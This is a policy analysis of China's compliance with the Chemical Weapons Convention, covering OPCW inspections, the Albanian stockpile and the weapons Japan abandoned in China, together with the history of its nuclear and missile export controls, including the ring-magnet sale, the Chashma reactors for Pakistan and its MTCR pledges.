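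China's proposals on the frequency of inspections are more contentious. It wanted fewer repeat visits to plants handling a group of Schedule 2 chemicals known as 2B04. Demand for these chemicals has grown because manufacturers use them in flame retardants that replace older products containing chlorine or bromine. Plants handling them now make up 60–70% of declared Schedule 2 facilities, and China argued that inspecting these plants was contributing to the OPCW's backlog.

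China also proposed changing how the OPCW selects other chemical plants, those that make unscheduled organic chemicals, for inspection. The OPCW gives priority to plants it has never inspected. It expects to run out of uninspected plants in many countries within five to eight years, after which inspections would concentrate on the roughly 30 states that still had some. China suggested counting plants last inspected long ago as uninspected, which would send inspectors back to countries with smaller industries. Repeat visits would focus on plants with earlier unresolved questions or large changes in output.

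Throughout the paper, China insisted that reform should not add to the burden on industry. It wanted simpler procedures and less "arbitrary discretion" in judging inspection results. It also wanted member states to approve any temporary measures by the OPCW's staff.

One can read this as technical reform. The treaty already provides that risk should determine how often inspectors return to a Schedule 2 plant, and a fixed number of inspectors do more good at risky plants than at safe ones. China also worked extensively on the catalogue, which makes its declarations easier to check.

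China's position can also be read as an attempt to reduce inspections of its own plants. China has the most declared plants, so it would gain the most from fewer repeat visits. The 2B04 proposal affects Schedule 2 inspections, which have no national cap to limit how many China receives. China did not offer to accept more inspections at other plants in exchange.

The chemistry gives some reason for caution about 2B04 chemicals. They all contain a phosphorus atom bonded to a small carbon group, a bond also found in the nerve agents sarin and VX. One of them, dimethyl methylphosphonate, is a flame retardant and a possible starting material for sarin. Others would be much harder to turn into a weapon, and it would be sensible to reduce visits to plants that make only those, but not to plants across the whole group. China asked the OPCW to review the risk at 2B04 plants and reduce inspections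 "accordingly", which assumes that the review would find the risk to be low.

The conference settled none of this. Members were divided over Syria's use of chemical weapons and adopted only a procedural report, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. In November 2025, China was still calling for reform of industry inspections.

### China's former weapons plants and the Albanian stockpile

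The convention also requires each member to declare any plant that has made chemical weapons at any time since 1 January 1946, and then to destroy it or convert it to peaceful use under OPCW supervision. China declared that it had once had such plants but did not declare a stockpile of its own.

The two declarations are compatible because the duty to declare weapons covers only those a state still has when the treaty takes effect for it. China therefore did not have to list any it had already destroyed. As a result, there is no public account of how much the plants made or where it went. China has also not published a separate figure for inspections of the former plants. In its April 2023 figures, industry and abandoned weapons account for all 621 inspections.

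At least some Chinese chemical weapons seem to have gone to Albania, China's close ally until the late 1970s. In 2003 Albania declared about 16 tonnes of chemical agent, mostly sulphur mustard, which it had kept in bunkers in the hills near Tirana. The containers had Chinese markings. In 2007 Albania became the first country to finish destroying its declared arsenal under the convention.

The transfer did not break the convention, which took effect two decades later. But Article III requires each party to declare any chemical weapons it has transferred or received since 1946, so China should have reported the shipment in its first declaration. China is not publicly known to have acknowledged the shipment, but declarations are confidential, so it may have told only the OPCW.

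The U.S. State Department's *Condition (10)(C) Annual Report on Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2024) finds Iran in non-compliance partly because of a similar omission, its failure to declare chemical weapons it sent to Libya. The report's assessment of China does not mention Albania. China may have declared the transfer, the department may have evidence only in the Iranian case, or the department may no longer think the matter worth raising.

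### The chemical weapons Japan abandoned

China hosts inspections of the chemical weapons that Japan abandoned there. Searchers have found these weapons at more than 120 places in 18 provinces and province-level regions, and China's State Council Information Office says they have poisoned more than 2,000 people since the war. The convention requires Japan to destroy the weapons and supply the money, technology and experts, and it requires China to cooperate. China agreed to let Japan destroy the weapons on Chinese soil, and the two governments signed memorandums on the work in 1999 and 2012.

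According to China's Foreign Ministry (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on July 30, 2026*, 2026), Japan should have finished destroying the chemical weapons it abandoned in China by 2007. It has missed four deadlines, and the current plan ends in 2027. By the end of March 2023, the two countries had destroyed 65,903 items. The work has been slow even where the weapons' location is known. At Haerbaling in Jilin province, the largest site, teams dug up 29,358 weapons between January 2018 and January 2023 but destroyed only 12,705.

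China blames the delays on a lack of effort and money from Japan. In November 2026 its delegation in The Hague said that Japan had cut its budget for the work by 22% that year, according to Xinhua's *China urges Japan to accelerate destruction of abandoned chemical weapons* (2026). Japan itself had reported a 6.8% fall in spending for 2025, according to Xinhua's *China urges Japan to speed up disposal of abandoned chemical weapons* (2025). China also wants Japan to provide better information on burial sites and to clean up contaminated soil and water. Global Times, a newspaper owned by the Chinese Communist Party, summarised Japan's position in *OPCW's visit to China offers an objective view* (2026) as stressing its "huge sacrifices" and "contributions", phrases the newspaper quoted in order to dispute them.

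China's Foreign Ministry acknowledged in 2023 that the pandemic had caused some of the delay, halting destruction at Haerbaling until 2021 and at Harbin until 2022, the year of the fourth missed deadline. It said China had made entry as easy as possible for Japanese staff. China helped draw up each new plan before the Executive Council approved it, so the extensions had China's consent.

The inspections of abandoned weapons mainly check whether Japan is keeping its promises. They made up nearly a quarter of the 621 inspections that China had received by April 2023, so China's inspection totals overstate how much outside scrutiny its own activities receive. They also show that China can work with foreign inspectors and Japan, a former enemy, at sensitive sites for decades. In late August and early September 2026, the OPCW's Director-General and diplomats from 12 countries toured three sites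 in Jilin at China's invitation, according to China's Foreign Ministry (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 7, 2026*, 2026).

China's attitude to inspectors also depends on whose conduct they are inspecting. In the March 2026 statement, Shen asked the OPCW to strengthen its monitoring and verification of the Japanese weapons. But China has asked for simpler procedures and fewer visits to some plants in chemical industry inspections, to which it is itself subject.

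### US allegations about military research

Since 2021, the United States has said it cannot certify China's compliance with the convention. It is concerned about Chinese research on toxins and on what it calls pharmaceutical-based agents, drugs such as fentanyl that can knock people out or kill them. Russian forces used fentanyl derivatives to end a hostage siege in a Moscow theatre in 2002, and more than 100 hostages died.

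In its April 2024 report, which covers 2023, the U.S. State Department alleged that scientists at a Chinese military institute had expressed interest in military uses of such drugs, and that other organisations were doing military research on animal venoms and marine toxins. A year later, the U.S. State Department (2025) left its chemical findings to a separate report but noted that American diplomats had raised the same concerns at the OPCW in November 2024. According to The Washington Times (2025), Under Secretary of State Bonnie Jenkins spoke there of "compliance concerns" about research with "potential dual-use applications".

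The 2024 report found four countries in non-compliance: Myanmar, Iran, Russia and Syria. The department made a weaker judgment about China, saying only that it could not certify compliance. The report's unclassified text describes no production, stockpile or use of a chemical weapon by China. The convention allows research on toxic drugs for medicine or protection against chemical weapons, so the dispute is about the purpose of the research.

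China replied in talks in November 2023 that it does not use fentanyl for law enforcement. This does not answer the American allegation, which concerns military research. China also objected to a 2021 decision by the OPCW's members that spraying drugs that act on the central nervous system is inconsistent with law enforcement, one of the purposes for which the convention permits toxic chemicals. In a joint statement with Iran, Russia and Syria, it argued that states may choose their own methods of law enforcement as long as the types and quantities of chemicals are consistent with that purpose.

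Routine inspections can do little to settle the question. Fentanyl and most marine toxins are not on any of the three schedules, although saxitoxin, a shellfish poison, is on Schedule 1. Inspectors have access to one military laboratory, at the Academy of Military Sciences' Institute of Chemical Defence, where they check China's declared work with Schedule 1 chemicals. They would have no routine reason to ask another institute about its fentanyl experiments.

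A laboratory's purpose is also hard to infer from its expertise, because identifying poisons in a blood sample requires much of the knowledge that a weapons programme would need. The OPCW has designated a laboratory at China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences to analyse samples on its behalf, and the US Commerce Department imposed sanctions on the same academy in 2021.

Any of these institutes could be subject to a challenge inspection, but no government is publicly known to have requested one, in China or anywhere else. The U.S. State Department says it prefers to try diplomacy first in most cases, but it does not rule out a request. A request could also backfire, because if inspectors found fentanyl and a plausible medical explanation for it, the accusation would remain unproven and China could claim to have been cleared.

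China has opposed giving the OPCW other ways to assign blame. In 2018 it was one of 24 states that voted against a decision that led to a team to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. It then voted against the OPCW's budget five years in a row because the budget paid for that work. China says investigations should follow the convention's own procedures, which include challenge inspections.

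## Nuclear export licensing and the supplier groups

China's main duties in nuclear non-proliferation concern what it sells abroad. The NPT lets China keep nuclear weapons, so no outside body can inspect its nuclear industry as the OPCW inspects its chemical plants. Since the 1980s, China has replaced unpublished export approvals with published regulations and gradually demanded more from foreign buyers, at least on paper.

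### Three conditions of supply

A condition of supply is something a buyer must promise, or already have in place, before the exporter will ship. For example, a buyer might have to promise not to use the goods in nuclear explosives. The most disputed conditions concern safeguards, and China has accepted three of these at different times.

Article III.2 of the NPT requires *safeguards on the exported item*. A country that buys a reactor must let the IAEA check the fuel in it and the plutonium it produces. The condition does not require inspections at the country's other sites, even one that makes nuclear weapons.

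In May 1996, China pledged not to help unsafeguarded nuclear facilities. The pledge applies according to where the buyer will use the goods, so it also covers ordinary-looking parts and technical advice. China can still supply a buyer that has unsafeguarded plants, as long as it does not help those plants.

The full-scope safeguards condition requires the buyer to accept safeguards on all its nuclear activities. The NPT already requires this of members without nuclear weapons, so the condition mainly affects the few countries outside the treaty, such as India and Pakistan.

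Pakistan has power reactors under safeguards at Chashma, in Punjab, and an unsafeguarded plant at Kahuta that enriches uranium for weapons. The three conditions lead to different results there:

| Condition | A reactor for Chashma | Centrifuge parts for Kahuta |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on the exported item | Allowed | Barred if the parts count as specially designed nuclear equipment |
| No help to unsafeguarded facilities | Allowed | Barred |
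| Full-scope safeguards | Barred | Barred |

### Internal approvals and the ring magnets

China's 1987 regulations on nuclear materials required anyone holding enriched uranium, plutonium or similar materials inside the country to have a licence, guard the materials and account for them. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs also lists detailed rules from 1990 for applying the regulations. Accurate records make it harder for material to leave the country unnoticed, but reactors and centrifuge parts are not nuclear material, so their export needed separate rules.

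For most of the next decade China had no published rules of that kind. It had three principles from the 1980s: buyers must use nuclear exports only for peaceful purposes, accept IAEA safeguards on them, and not pass them on without China's consent. Officials applied these principles through internal approvals, which the political scientist Weixing Hu (1994) described. The China National Nuclear Corporation (CNNC), a state company that had replaced the nuclear ministry in 1988, approved its own subsidiaries' exports with a "ratification document". Customs officers usually let through anything that came with one. The Foreign Ministry did not always know about sensitive exports, yet had to answer foreign protests about them.

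By 1993 China had published a list of controlled exports, but it left out almost all nuclear goods. Heavy water, which some reactors need, was on the list only because China classed it as a chemical. CNNC also had good reasons to approve sales. As Hu explained, military orders had fallen in the 1980s, the nuclear industry employed more than 300,000 people, and switching to civilian products had been harder for it than for other defence industries.

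In early 1996 American newspapers reported that a CNNC subsidiary had sold about 5,000 ring magnets to the Kahuta laboratory the year before. Such magnets hold the top of a centrifuge's spinning rotor in place almost without friction. The order was worth only about $70,000, and it clearly conflicted with China's principle of requiring safeguards. But the seller belonged to the corporation that approved nuclear exports, and customs officers had no published list showing that the magnets needed a licence.

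The US government said it had no evidence that China's leaders had approved the sale, and decided in May 1996 not to impose sanctions. China made its pledge about unsafeguarded facilities at the same time. The sale was a failure of domestic control if the leaders did not know about it, but if they did, it raised the question of whether China had broken its NPT promise not to help other countries get nuclear weapons. Outsiders had little chance of telling whether the leaders had known, because China's controls were unpublished and they could not look up what the rules required or which office should have refused the sale.

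### The rules of 1997 and 1998

The State Council made the pledge binding on Chinese companies in May 1997, with a circular that served as an interim rule. According to the US State Department's *China's Nuclear and Dual-Use Export Controls* (1998), the circular barred the supply of listed nuclear and dual-use goods to facilities outside IAEA safeguards, and also covered expert visits and information exchanges. Before selling dual-use goods to a country outside the NPT, a company had to ask the China Atomic Energy Authority (CAEA) whether the receiving facility was under safeguards, which Pakistan's Kahuta enrichment plant was not. The company also needed an end-user certificate from the importing government.

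However, the CAEA was still closely tied to CNNC, so the nuclear industry was partly checking itself. The CAEA became a separate agency in 1998, and CNNC lost its export control functions when the government reorganised it the following year, according to Xu's *China's evolving nuclear export control regime* (2019). This separation probably mattered as much as the circular, because it removed the conflict of interest behind the magnet sale. Xu works for a research institute owned by CNNC, though he is fairly critical of the early system.

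Full regulations on nuclear exports followed on 10 September 1997. They allowed only companies designated by the State Council to export nuclear goods, and required the recipient government to promise peaceful use, IAEA safeguards, physical protection of nuclear material, and no transfer to a third country without China's consent. The government could suspend exports if the recipient broke its promises or there was a danger of proliferation. The State Department described the attached control list as "substantively identical" to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list of nuclear goods. China therefore controlled the same goods as the group almost seven years before joining it, but did not yet adopt the group's condition of full-scope safeguards.

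The rules on nuclear dual-use goods followed on 10 June 1998, and China again took its list from the Nuclear Suppliers Group. John Wolf, then the US assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation, told Congress that Chinese negotiators had objected that a list was complicated to draw up and that they could not simply copy one (Wolf 2004, in *China in the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG)*). An American colleague of Wolf's pointed out that the IAEA had already published the group's list in Chinese. When China's list appeared, Wolf said, the entries were the same "right down to the indentations".

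Dual-use goods include machine tools and electronics that many firms make, so the State Council did not restrict this trade to a few designated exporters. Any company could apply for a licence once it had registered with the trade ministry. The State Council's 2007 version of these rules requires three promises from the recipient:

- not to use the goods, or copies of them, for nuclear explosions or for any purpose other than the declared one;
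- not to use them in nuclear fuel work that is outside IAEA safeguards;
- not to pass them on to anyone else without the Chinese government's consent.

The second promise makes the 1996 pledge a contractual obligation. Extending it to copies closes a loophole, since a buyer could otherwise import one machine for a safeguarded plant and reproduce it for a secret one. The trade ministry had 45 working days to decide jointly with the CAEA, and had to involve the Foreign Ministry if the sale affected foreign policy.

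Xu reports that the ministry sometimes denied licences for variable frequency drives, which control the speed of electric motors and can run centrifuges, because of the destination, the quantity, the specifications or missing information about the buyer. He gives no figures, so it is hard to tell how often this happened. The 1998 regulations remained in force until the 2024 dual-use regulation replaced them.

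### Why China joined the weaker group first

China joined the Zangger Committee, its first supplier group, on 16 October 1997, five weeks after issuing its nuclear export regulations. The committee dates from the early 1970s. Its members require only the safeguards in Article III.2 of the NPT when they export goods on a shared "trigger list".

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) began after India tested a nuclear device in 1974. Since 1992 its members have made full-scope safeguards a condition for supplying trigger-list goods to states without nuclear-weapon status under the NPT. A "grandfather clause" lets a new member complete contracts it signed before joining. Members decide by consensus.

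In 1995, during talks on bringing a US–China nuclear cooperation agreement into effect, the United States asked China to join either the Zangger Committee or the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). According to Wolf, China chose the Zangger Committee because it was supplying Pakistan with the Chashma reactor. The reactor would be under safeguards, which met the committee's condition, but the NSG required safeguards on the buyer's whole nuclear programme, and Pakistan did not accept them.

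Hu had argued that China stayed out of the NSG, which had already invited it to join, because Chinese leaders regarded the group as a cartel of industrialised countries that kept nuclear technology from developing ones. They may well have believed this, but it does not explain why China preferred the Zangger Committee, which consisted largely of the same countries; Chashma explains that choice better.

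China's later approach to the NSG fits this explanation too. In 2002 and late 2003, Chinese officials asked how the grandfather clause worked. China applied on 26 January 2004, and the group admitted it that May. In *China Enters the Nuclear Suppliers Group*, Lucas welcomed China's admission as a way for all five recognised nuclear-weapon states to coordinate their export controls.

Wolf supported China's admission because he expected regular contact with other suppliers to influence Chinese officials. He admitted that China still needed to get better at spotting risky exports and stopping them at the border. But he wrongly expected that China's nuclear sales would not cause the kind of trouble that Russia's sales to India had, "as this is not an issue for China".

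### What China changed after joining

In its application, China promised to put full-scope safeguards into its domestic rules. The State Council did so only on 9 November 2006, when it revised the 1997 regulations. The revised Article 5 requires the recipient government to have a full-scope safeguards agreement in force with the IAEA. The only exception is for states with voluntary safeguards agreements, meaning the nuclear-weapon states.

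The revision also bars a country that buys Chinese enrichment technology from using it, or any plant derived from it, to make uranium enriched above 20% without China's agreement. This limit still allows ordinary reactor fuel. Power reactors typically use uranium enriched to less than 5%, while weapons typically use about 90%, according to the Arms Control Association's *China Updates Nuclear Export Regulations*.

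Other changes aimed to stop exporters from avoiding the licence requirement. The definition of an export now included gifts, exhibitions, aid and scientific cooperation, and the rules also covered goods leaving bonded warehouses and export-processing zones. Customs officers gained the power to question whether a shipment needed a licence and to make the exporter get an answer from the Ministry of Commerce. The government could now suspend exports over the risk of nuclear terrorism as well as proliferation.

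The old regulations said only that violators would be punished under the relevant laws. The new ones set a fine of one to five times the turnover for illegally exporting listed technology, or 50,000 to 250,000 yuan ($7,400 to $37,000) if the turnover was below 50,000 yuan. For physical goods, they referred to customs law.

The State Council revised the dual-use regulations on 26 January 2007. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2010) says that the revisions to the nuclear export and dual-use regulations introduced full-scope safeguards and a catch-all clause. The catch-all clause is in the dual-use regulations, since the nuclear export regulations apply only to listed goods. China had already told the Zangger Committee in 1997 that its officials could block exports of unlisted goods, but putting that power in a regulation gave exporters notice of it.

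### Licensing a reactor vessel

Suppose a Chinese factory has made a pressure vessel, the steel container that holds a reactor's core, for a power plant in a country with full-scope safeguards. The procedure below comes from the 2006 version of the nuclear export regulations.

1. The factory finds an exporter. Only companies designated by the State Council may sell nuclear goods abroad, so a manufacturer without that status has to sell through one that has it.
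2. The exporter collects its documents. These include proof of its designation, a copy of the contract, the end-user certificate and the recipient's promises under Article 5. The recipient must promise not to use the vessel for nuclear explosions, or pass it on without the CAEA's written consent.
3. The exporter applies to the CAEA, which has 15 working days to review the application.
4. If the CAEA agrees, it sends the file to the Ministry of Commerce, which has another 15 working days and can consult the defence-industry authorities. For nuclear material, such as reactor fuel, the file goes to the defence-industry authorities instead. Either review can take an extra 15 working days in special circumstances.
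5. If the sale could seriously affect national security, the public interest or foreign policy, the reviewers must consult the Foreign Ministry and other departments. If necessary, they refer it to the State Council, which has no deadline.
6. The Ministry of Commerce issues the licence and notifies the CAEA in writing. If the exporter then wants to ship something different, it must return the licence and apply again.
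7. The exporter presents the licence to customs.

An ordinary application should therefore take 30 working days, or 60 with both extensions. The exporter cannot avoid the controls by sending the vessel in pieces, because under the notes to the 2018 control list, an item stays controlled when it is shipped as components. The notes also extend the controls to used equipment, and to technology and software for the listed goods. Published information and basic research are exempt.

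The export of a Chinese reactor vessel to a Pakistani nuclear power plant should be refused at the second step, because Pakistan has no full-scope safeguards agreement. China has nevertheless exported such vessels to Pakistan.

### Chashma

In 1990 China agreed to supply Pakistan's first Chinese reactor, Chashma 1, which started up in 2000. A second unit of the same type entered commercial operation in 2011. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Pakistan* (2025) dates the contract for unit 2 to 2000, while the Arms Control Association refers to an agreement completed in 2004. Both dates are before China joined the NSG, so the grandfather clause covered the deal. Wolf told Congress that Washington would have preferred no such cooperation but that the group's rules allowed it.

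Units 3 and 4 caused a much bigger dispute. Pakistan announced them in June 2008 and signed the main construction contract with China in June 2010, six years after China joined the NSG. China agreed to lend 82% of the $1.9 billion cost and to supply fuel for the reactors' lifetime. When other NSG members raised questions, China argued that the earlier contracts exempted these units as well, and that the arrangements were consistent with those for units 1 and 2.

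The dates are the main problem with this argument. A clause that protects existing contracts does not normally cover a new contract for additional reactors at the same site. It might if China had promised Pakistan those reactors before May 2004, but China has published no such agreement. In his testimony that month, Wolf mentioned only unit 2 as a pending sale and said China had promised to give the group its details.

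Opponents also had broader concerns about Pakistan. The centrifuge network run by Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had led the Kahuta laboratory, supplied Libya, Iran and North Korea. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group quoted by the World Nuclear Association, wrote in 2018 that Pakistan had "barely separated" its civil and military nuclear facilities. Chinese fuel may help the weapons programme indirectly, because Pakistan mines little uranium and can keep more of it for its military reactors at Khushab if its power stations run on imported fuel.

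China's best defence of its reactor sales to Pakistan is that the reactors, at Chashma, are under IAEA safeguards. Article III.2 of the NPT requires no more than that, so the sales are consistent with the treaty. Inspectors can check whether anyone removes fuel from Chashma, and according to the World Nuclear Association, Pakistan's weapons programme developed independently of its civilian fuel cycle. Pakistan also has serious power shortages.

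Supporters of the sales can also point to India. It too has nuclear weapons and is outside the NPT, yet the NSG exempted it from the full-scope condition in 2008 at American urging. China and Pakistan signed an agreement on units 3 and 4 shortly afterwards and presented it as a counterweight to the American deal with India. The complaint of double standards has some merit, but the NSG's members agreed to India's exemption by consensus and never agreed to one for Pakistan.

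The Pakistani sales are harder to reconcile with China's own regulations. The full-scope condition in Article 5 has applied since November 2006, and the text does not exempt contracts signed before then, let alone later ones. The State Council may have approved the sales under the special procedure for exports that affect foreign policy. That procedure does not expressly allow it to waive Article 5, although the State Council wrote the regulations and presumably could have made an exception. No published decision states the legal basis the licensing officials used.

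The grandfather argument is even harder to apply to the later sales. In 2013 Chinese companies signed contracts for two reactors near Karachi. These are at a different site from the Chashma units, have a different design, and are each more than three times as powerful. Other NSG members have had little means of stopping the sales. China is one of the 48 participating governments listed in the group's 2019 guidelines, and because the group decides by consensus, it can hardly censure a member.

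By October 2026, Pakistan had six operating reactors, all Chinese, and a seventh under construction, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Pakistan* (2026). The seventh, Chashma 5, is a 1,200-megawatt unit. The two countries signed the final contracts in June 2023, with China providing 85% of the estimated $4.8 billion, and builders poured the first concrete in December 2024.

In March 2026 the IAEA's Board of Governors unanimously approved a safeguards agreement for the unit, which should start operating by 2030, according to *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) Board of Governors Approves Safeguards Agreement*, from Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The ministry presented the vote as a sign of international confidence in Pakistan, but even a government that objects to the sale has reason to vote for safeguards so that the reactor is inspected.

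### What the IAEA can check in China

In non-nuclear-weapon states, the IAEA tries to verify that no nuclear material has gone into weapons. That aim does not apply in China, which has nuclear weapons and may lawfully make more material for them. Under its voluntary 1989 agreement, China offers the IAEA a list of civilian facilities, and the agency chooses which of them to inspect. These inspections provide no information about facilities that China has left off the list.

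The IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol, a model agreement giving it more information and wider access, after inspectors failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear programme before 1991. China signed its own version on 31 December 1998, and it took effect on 28 March 2002, according to the IAEA's published text. China was the first nuclear-weapon state to bring one into force.

China's Additional Protocol with the IAEA deals mainly with China's nuclear cooperation with states that have no nuclear weapons. China's reports help the agency detect undeclared programmes in those states, because it can compare them with what the buyers declare. If China reports selling reactor equipment to a country that never declared receiving it, the IAEA has a reason to ask that country questions.

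The protocol does not let the IAEA verify the size of China's arsenal or its stocks of weapons material. It also does not make the agency responsible for judging whether Chinese officials were right to license an export, or for finding companies that sold without a licence. It helps least with exports to Pakistan, the most controversial buyer, which has no additional protocol in force and reports only on the facilities it has placed under safeguards. The agency therefore has much less to compare with China's reports.

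### The Atomic Energy Law

Until 2025 China had no general law on nuclear energy, although the legislature had put one on its five-year plan as early as the 1990s. The NPC Observer's *Atomic Energy Law of the People's Republic of China* (2025) records three rounds of deliberation before the National People's Congress Standing Committee adopted the law on 12 September 2025, with effect from 15 January 2026. Zhang Kejian, a vice-minister of industry and information technology and head of the China Atomic Energy Authority, had told legislators that China already had more than ten major nuclear laws and regulations but lacked a basic law to tie them together.

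The Atomic Energy Law prohibits all forms of nuclear proliferation (Article 9) and requires licences for exports of nuclear and nuclear dual-use goods (Article 48). Article 49 requires the state to tightly restrict exports of equipment and technology for enriching uranium, reprocessing spent fuel and producing heavy water, which are the main routes to weapons material. It also encourages companies to export nuclear power equipment and fuel services. Article 43 turns the licensing and accounting of nuclear materials, which date from the 1987 regulations, into statutory duties.

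The law mentions neither the IAEA nor full-scope safeguards. The full-scope safeguards requirement, which Pakistan cannot meet, therefore still rests on Article 5 of the State Council's regulations, which the Council can change without the legislature's approval. Article 47 of the law requires China to honour its international "obligations and commitments" on imports and exports. That wording is broad enough to include commitments made to the NSG, but the article does not specify which commitments it covers or what happens if the government itself breaks one.

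The law is more specific about imports than about exports. China often has to promise foreign suppliers that it will use their nuclear goods peacefully, and MIIT handles these promises and the related safeguards. An importer that breaks these promises faces a fine of 2 million to 10 million yuan ($290,000 to $1.5 million), and the managers responsible can be fined up to 500,000 yuan each (Article 56). The same article sets no fine for illegal exports and refers to other laws and regulations instead. The State Council and the Central Military Commission make separate rules for military nuclear work (Article 59).

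## Missile exports, from political pledge to regulation

No treaty bans missile exports, so China could sell missiles abroad without breaking international law unless a UN embargo applied. The limits it accepted in the 1990s were political promises, which it made mainly to the United States in return for relief from sanctions. In August 2002 the State Council issued a regulation that made missile export controls binding on Chinese companies.

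### The Missile Technology Control Regime

The United States and six of its allies set up the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987. Its guidelines set out when members should refuse an export, and its annex lists the goods covered. Category I of the annex covers complete missiles that can carry at least 500 kg a distance of at least 300 km, their major subsystems and the facilities for producing them. Members apply a "strong presumption of denial" to these exports. Category II covers components, materials and test equipment, many of them dual-use, which members consider case by case.

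Wolfsthal (1994), in *U.S. and Chinese Views on Proliferation*, traces the 300 km range threshold of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) to the Soviet Scud-B, the most widely exported ballistic missile in history. The 500 kg payload threshold came from intelligence estimates of the minimum weight of a country's first nuclear weapon. The MTCR does not cover combat aircraft, although they can also deliver nuclear weapons.

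A government can commit itself to missile controls in four ways, and it can do any of them without the others:

- *A pledge to another government*, which can answer a breach with protests or sanctions but cannot take it to court.
- *Adherence to the guidelines*, by which a state applies the MTCR's rules without joining, as Israel and Romania announced they would.
- *Membership*, which requires the consent of every existing member and brings a say in changing the rules.
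- *A domestic rule*, which binds companies and lets officials punish them.

China has made pledges on missile exports and issued domestic rules, but it has never been a member of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR). Whether it adhered to the MTCR guidelines in the 1990s depends on what it had promised, which the Chinese and US governments disputed for years.

### The pledge of 1991 and the M-11

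China became a major missile exporter in the 1980s. It supplied Silkworm anti-ship missiles to Iran, and in 1988 American officials discovered that it had secretly sold Saudi Arabia about 30 DF-3 ballistic missiles with a range of 2,650 km. *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes* (Medeiros, 2002) states that a company run by the Chinese military handled the Saudi sale, reportedly for close to $3 billion, and that the head of the Communist Party personally approved it. Because China's leaders wanted the sale, a licensing system could hardly have stopped it.

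In June 1991 the United States imposed sanctions over missile technology deals by two Chinese companies. When Secretary of State James Baker visited Beijing that November, China agreed to abide by the MTCR's "guidelines and parameters". Foreign Minister Qian Qichen confirmed this in a letter that Washington received on 1 February 1992, according to the State Department's *China's Adherence to Missile Control Guidelines* (1992). The United States lifted the sanctions on 23 March (Morse, *U.S. Lifts Missile Sanctions on China*, 1992). In its 2003 white paper, China's State Council Information Office also used the phrase "guidelines and parameters" to describe the 1992 declaration.

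The two governments agreed on the wording but interpreted it differently, first over the M-11, a missile that China had developed mainly for export and that Pakistan wanted. Wolfsthal gives its reported range as 280 km with a payload of 800 kg. China argued that this put it below the 300 km threshold. The United States replied that it would fly more than 300 km with a lighter payload of 500 kg.

It was also unclear whether China's pledge covered components. The word "parameters" suggests the range and payload threshold, and the pledge did not mention the annex, where the MTCR lists components. According to the Congressional Research Service (2002), which does research for the US Congress, the State Department argued that China had accepted the guidelines but not the annex, but also reported that China had indicated it would control exports in line with both.

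It was also unclear which version of the guidelines applied. In January 1993 the members extended them to cover delivery systems for chemical and biological weapons as well as nuclear-capable missiles (Ozga 1994). According to a statement by the Missile Technology Control Regime, the members had already agreed in November 1991 that this was desirable, so China could have seen the change coming. But China had not promised to follow future revisions, and Medeiros describes it as having committed to the original guidelines.

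In August 1993 the United States determined that Chinese companies had transferred Category II items related to the M-11 to Pakistan, and imposed new sanctions. China denied breaking its promise. Selling M-11 parts was clearly a breach if the pledge covered the annex and the M-11, but not if it covered only complete missiles above the advertised threshold.

Wolfsthal considered it a violation because China knew how the United States understood the pledge. Baker had told reporters in Beijing that Chinese officials said the pledge would cover the M-9 and M-11. His statement is good evidence that he believed he had a promise on the M-11, but it is an American account of a private conversation. Medeiros found that senior US officials tended to oversell Chinese commitments in public, which made later disputes harder to resolve.

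### The statements of 1994 and 2000

In a joint statement with the United States on 4 October 1994, China agreed that once the United States had lifted the 1993 sanctions, it would not export ground-to-ground missiles "inherently capable" of carrying at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. According to the State Department's *Joint US-PRC Statement on Missile Proliferation* (1994), a missile counted if it had enough energy to carry that payload that far, whatever range and payload the seller advertised. On the American figures, this covered the M-11, but Wolfsthal noted that Chinese officials never said so, and US officials privately worried about the omission.

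China's pledge was stricter than the MTCR on complete ground-to-ground missiles, because it promised a total ban instead of a presumption of denial. It was less clear on parts. According to *U.S., China Sign Agreement on Missile Exports* (Scherr, 1994), Secretary of State Warren Christopher said the agreement banned exports of missiles and their components. But the State Department's description of the ban mentioned only missiles. The department also said it would "work toward" a Chinese commitment to the current MTCR guidelines, which suggests it did not think China had accepted the 1993 version.

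China addressed components more directly on 21 November 2000, when its Foreign Ministry said that China had "no intention to assist, in any way, any country" in developing ballistic missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons, as defined by the same threshold. It promised that China would publish a comprehensive control list, including dual-use goods, and require licences for everything on it. It also promised special care with exports to countries developing such missiles, even when the goods were not on the list. The full statement appears in Disarmament Diplomacy's *China Missile Export & US Sanctions Announcements* (2000).

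The statement's phrase "in any way" is broad enough to include parts, materials and technical advice, but the statement left out cruise missiles. It also expressed only an intention, which the United States interpreted as an obligation. The State Department's *U.S.-China Missile Agreement Implementation* (2001) says the arrangement "commits China" not to help.

| Date | China's undertaking | Were components covered? | What the United States did |
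|---|---|---|---|
| November 1991, confirmed February 1992 | Abide by the MTCR's "guidelines and parameters" | Disputed | Lifted the June 1991 sanctions |
| October 1994 | Export no ground-to-ground missiles above the threshold | Christopher said yes; the description of the ban did not mention them | Agreed to lift the August 1993 sanctions |
| November 2000 | Give no help with nuclear-capable ballistic missiles; publish a control list | Yes, by implication | Waived sanctions for past transfers to Pakistan and Iran; resumed satellite licensing |
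| August 2002 | Require licences under a domestic regulation | Yes, if listed or under the catch-all clause | No formal exchange |

The American waiver in 2000 applied only to past transfers. In September 2001 the United States again imposed missile sanctions, after a Chinese company transferred technology to Pakistan, according to a December 2002 report by the Congressional Research Service. As with the ring magnets six years earlier, Chinese customs officers had no published list to check such a shipment against.

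### The 2002 regulations

The State Council issued the missile export regulations as Decree 361 on 22 August 2002, and they took effect the same day. Xinhua's *Full Text of China's Regulations on Export Control of Missiles* (2002) gives all 24 articles. Besides sales, the regulations cover gifts, exhibitions, technical assistance and scientific cooperation (Article 2). The State Council added similar wording to its nuclear export rules four years later.

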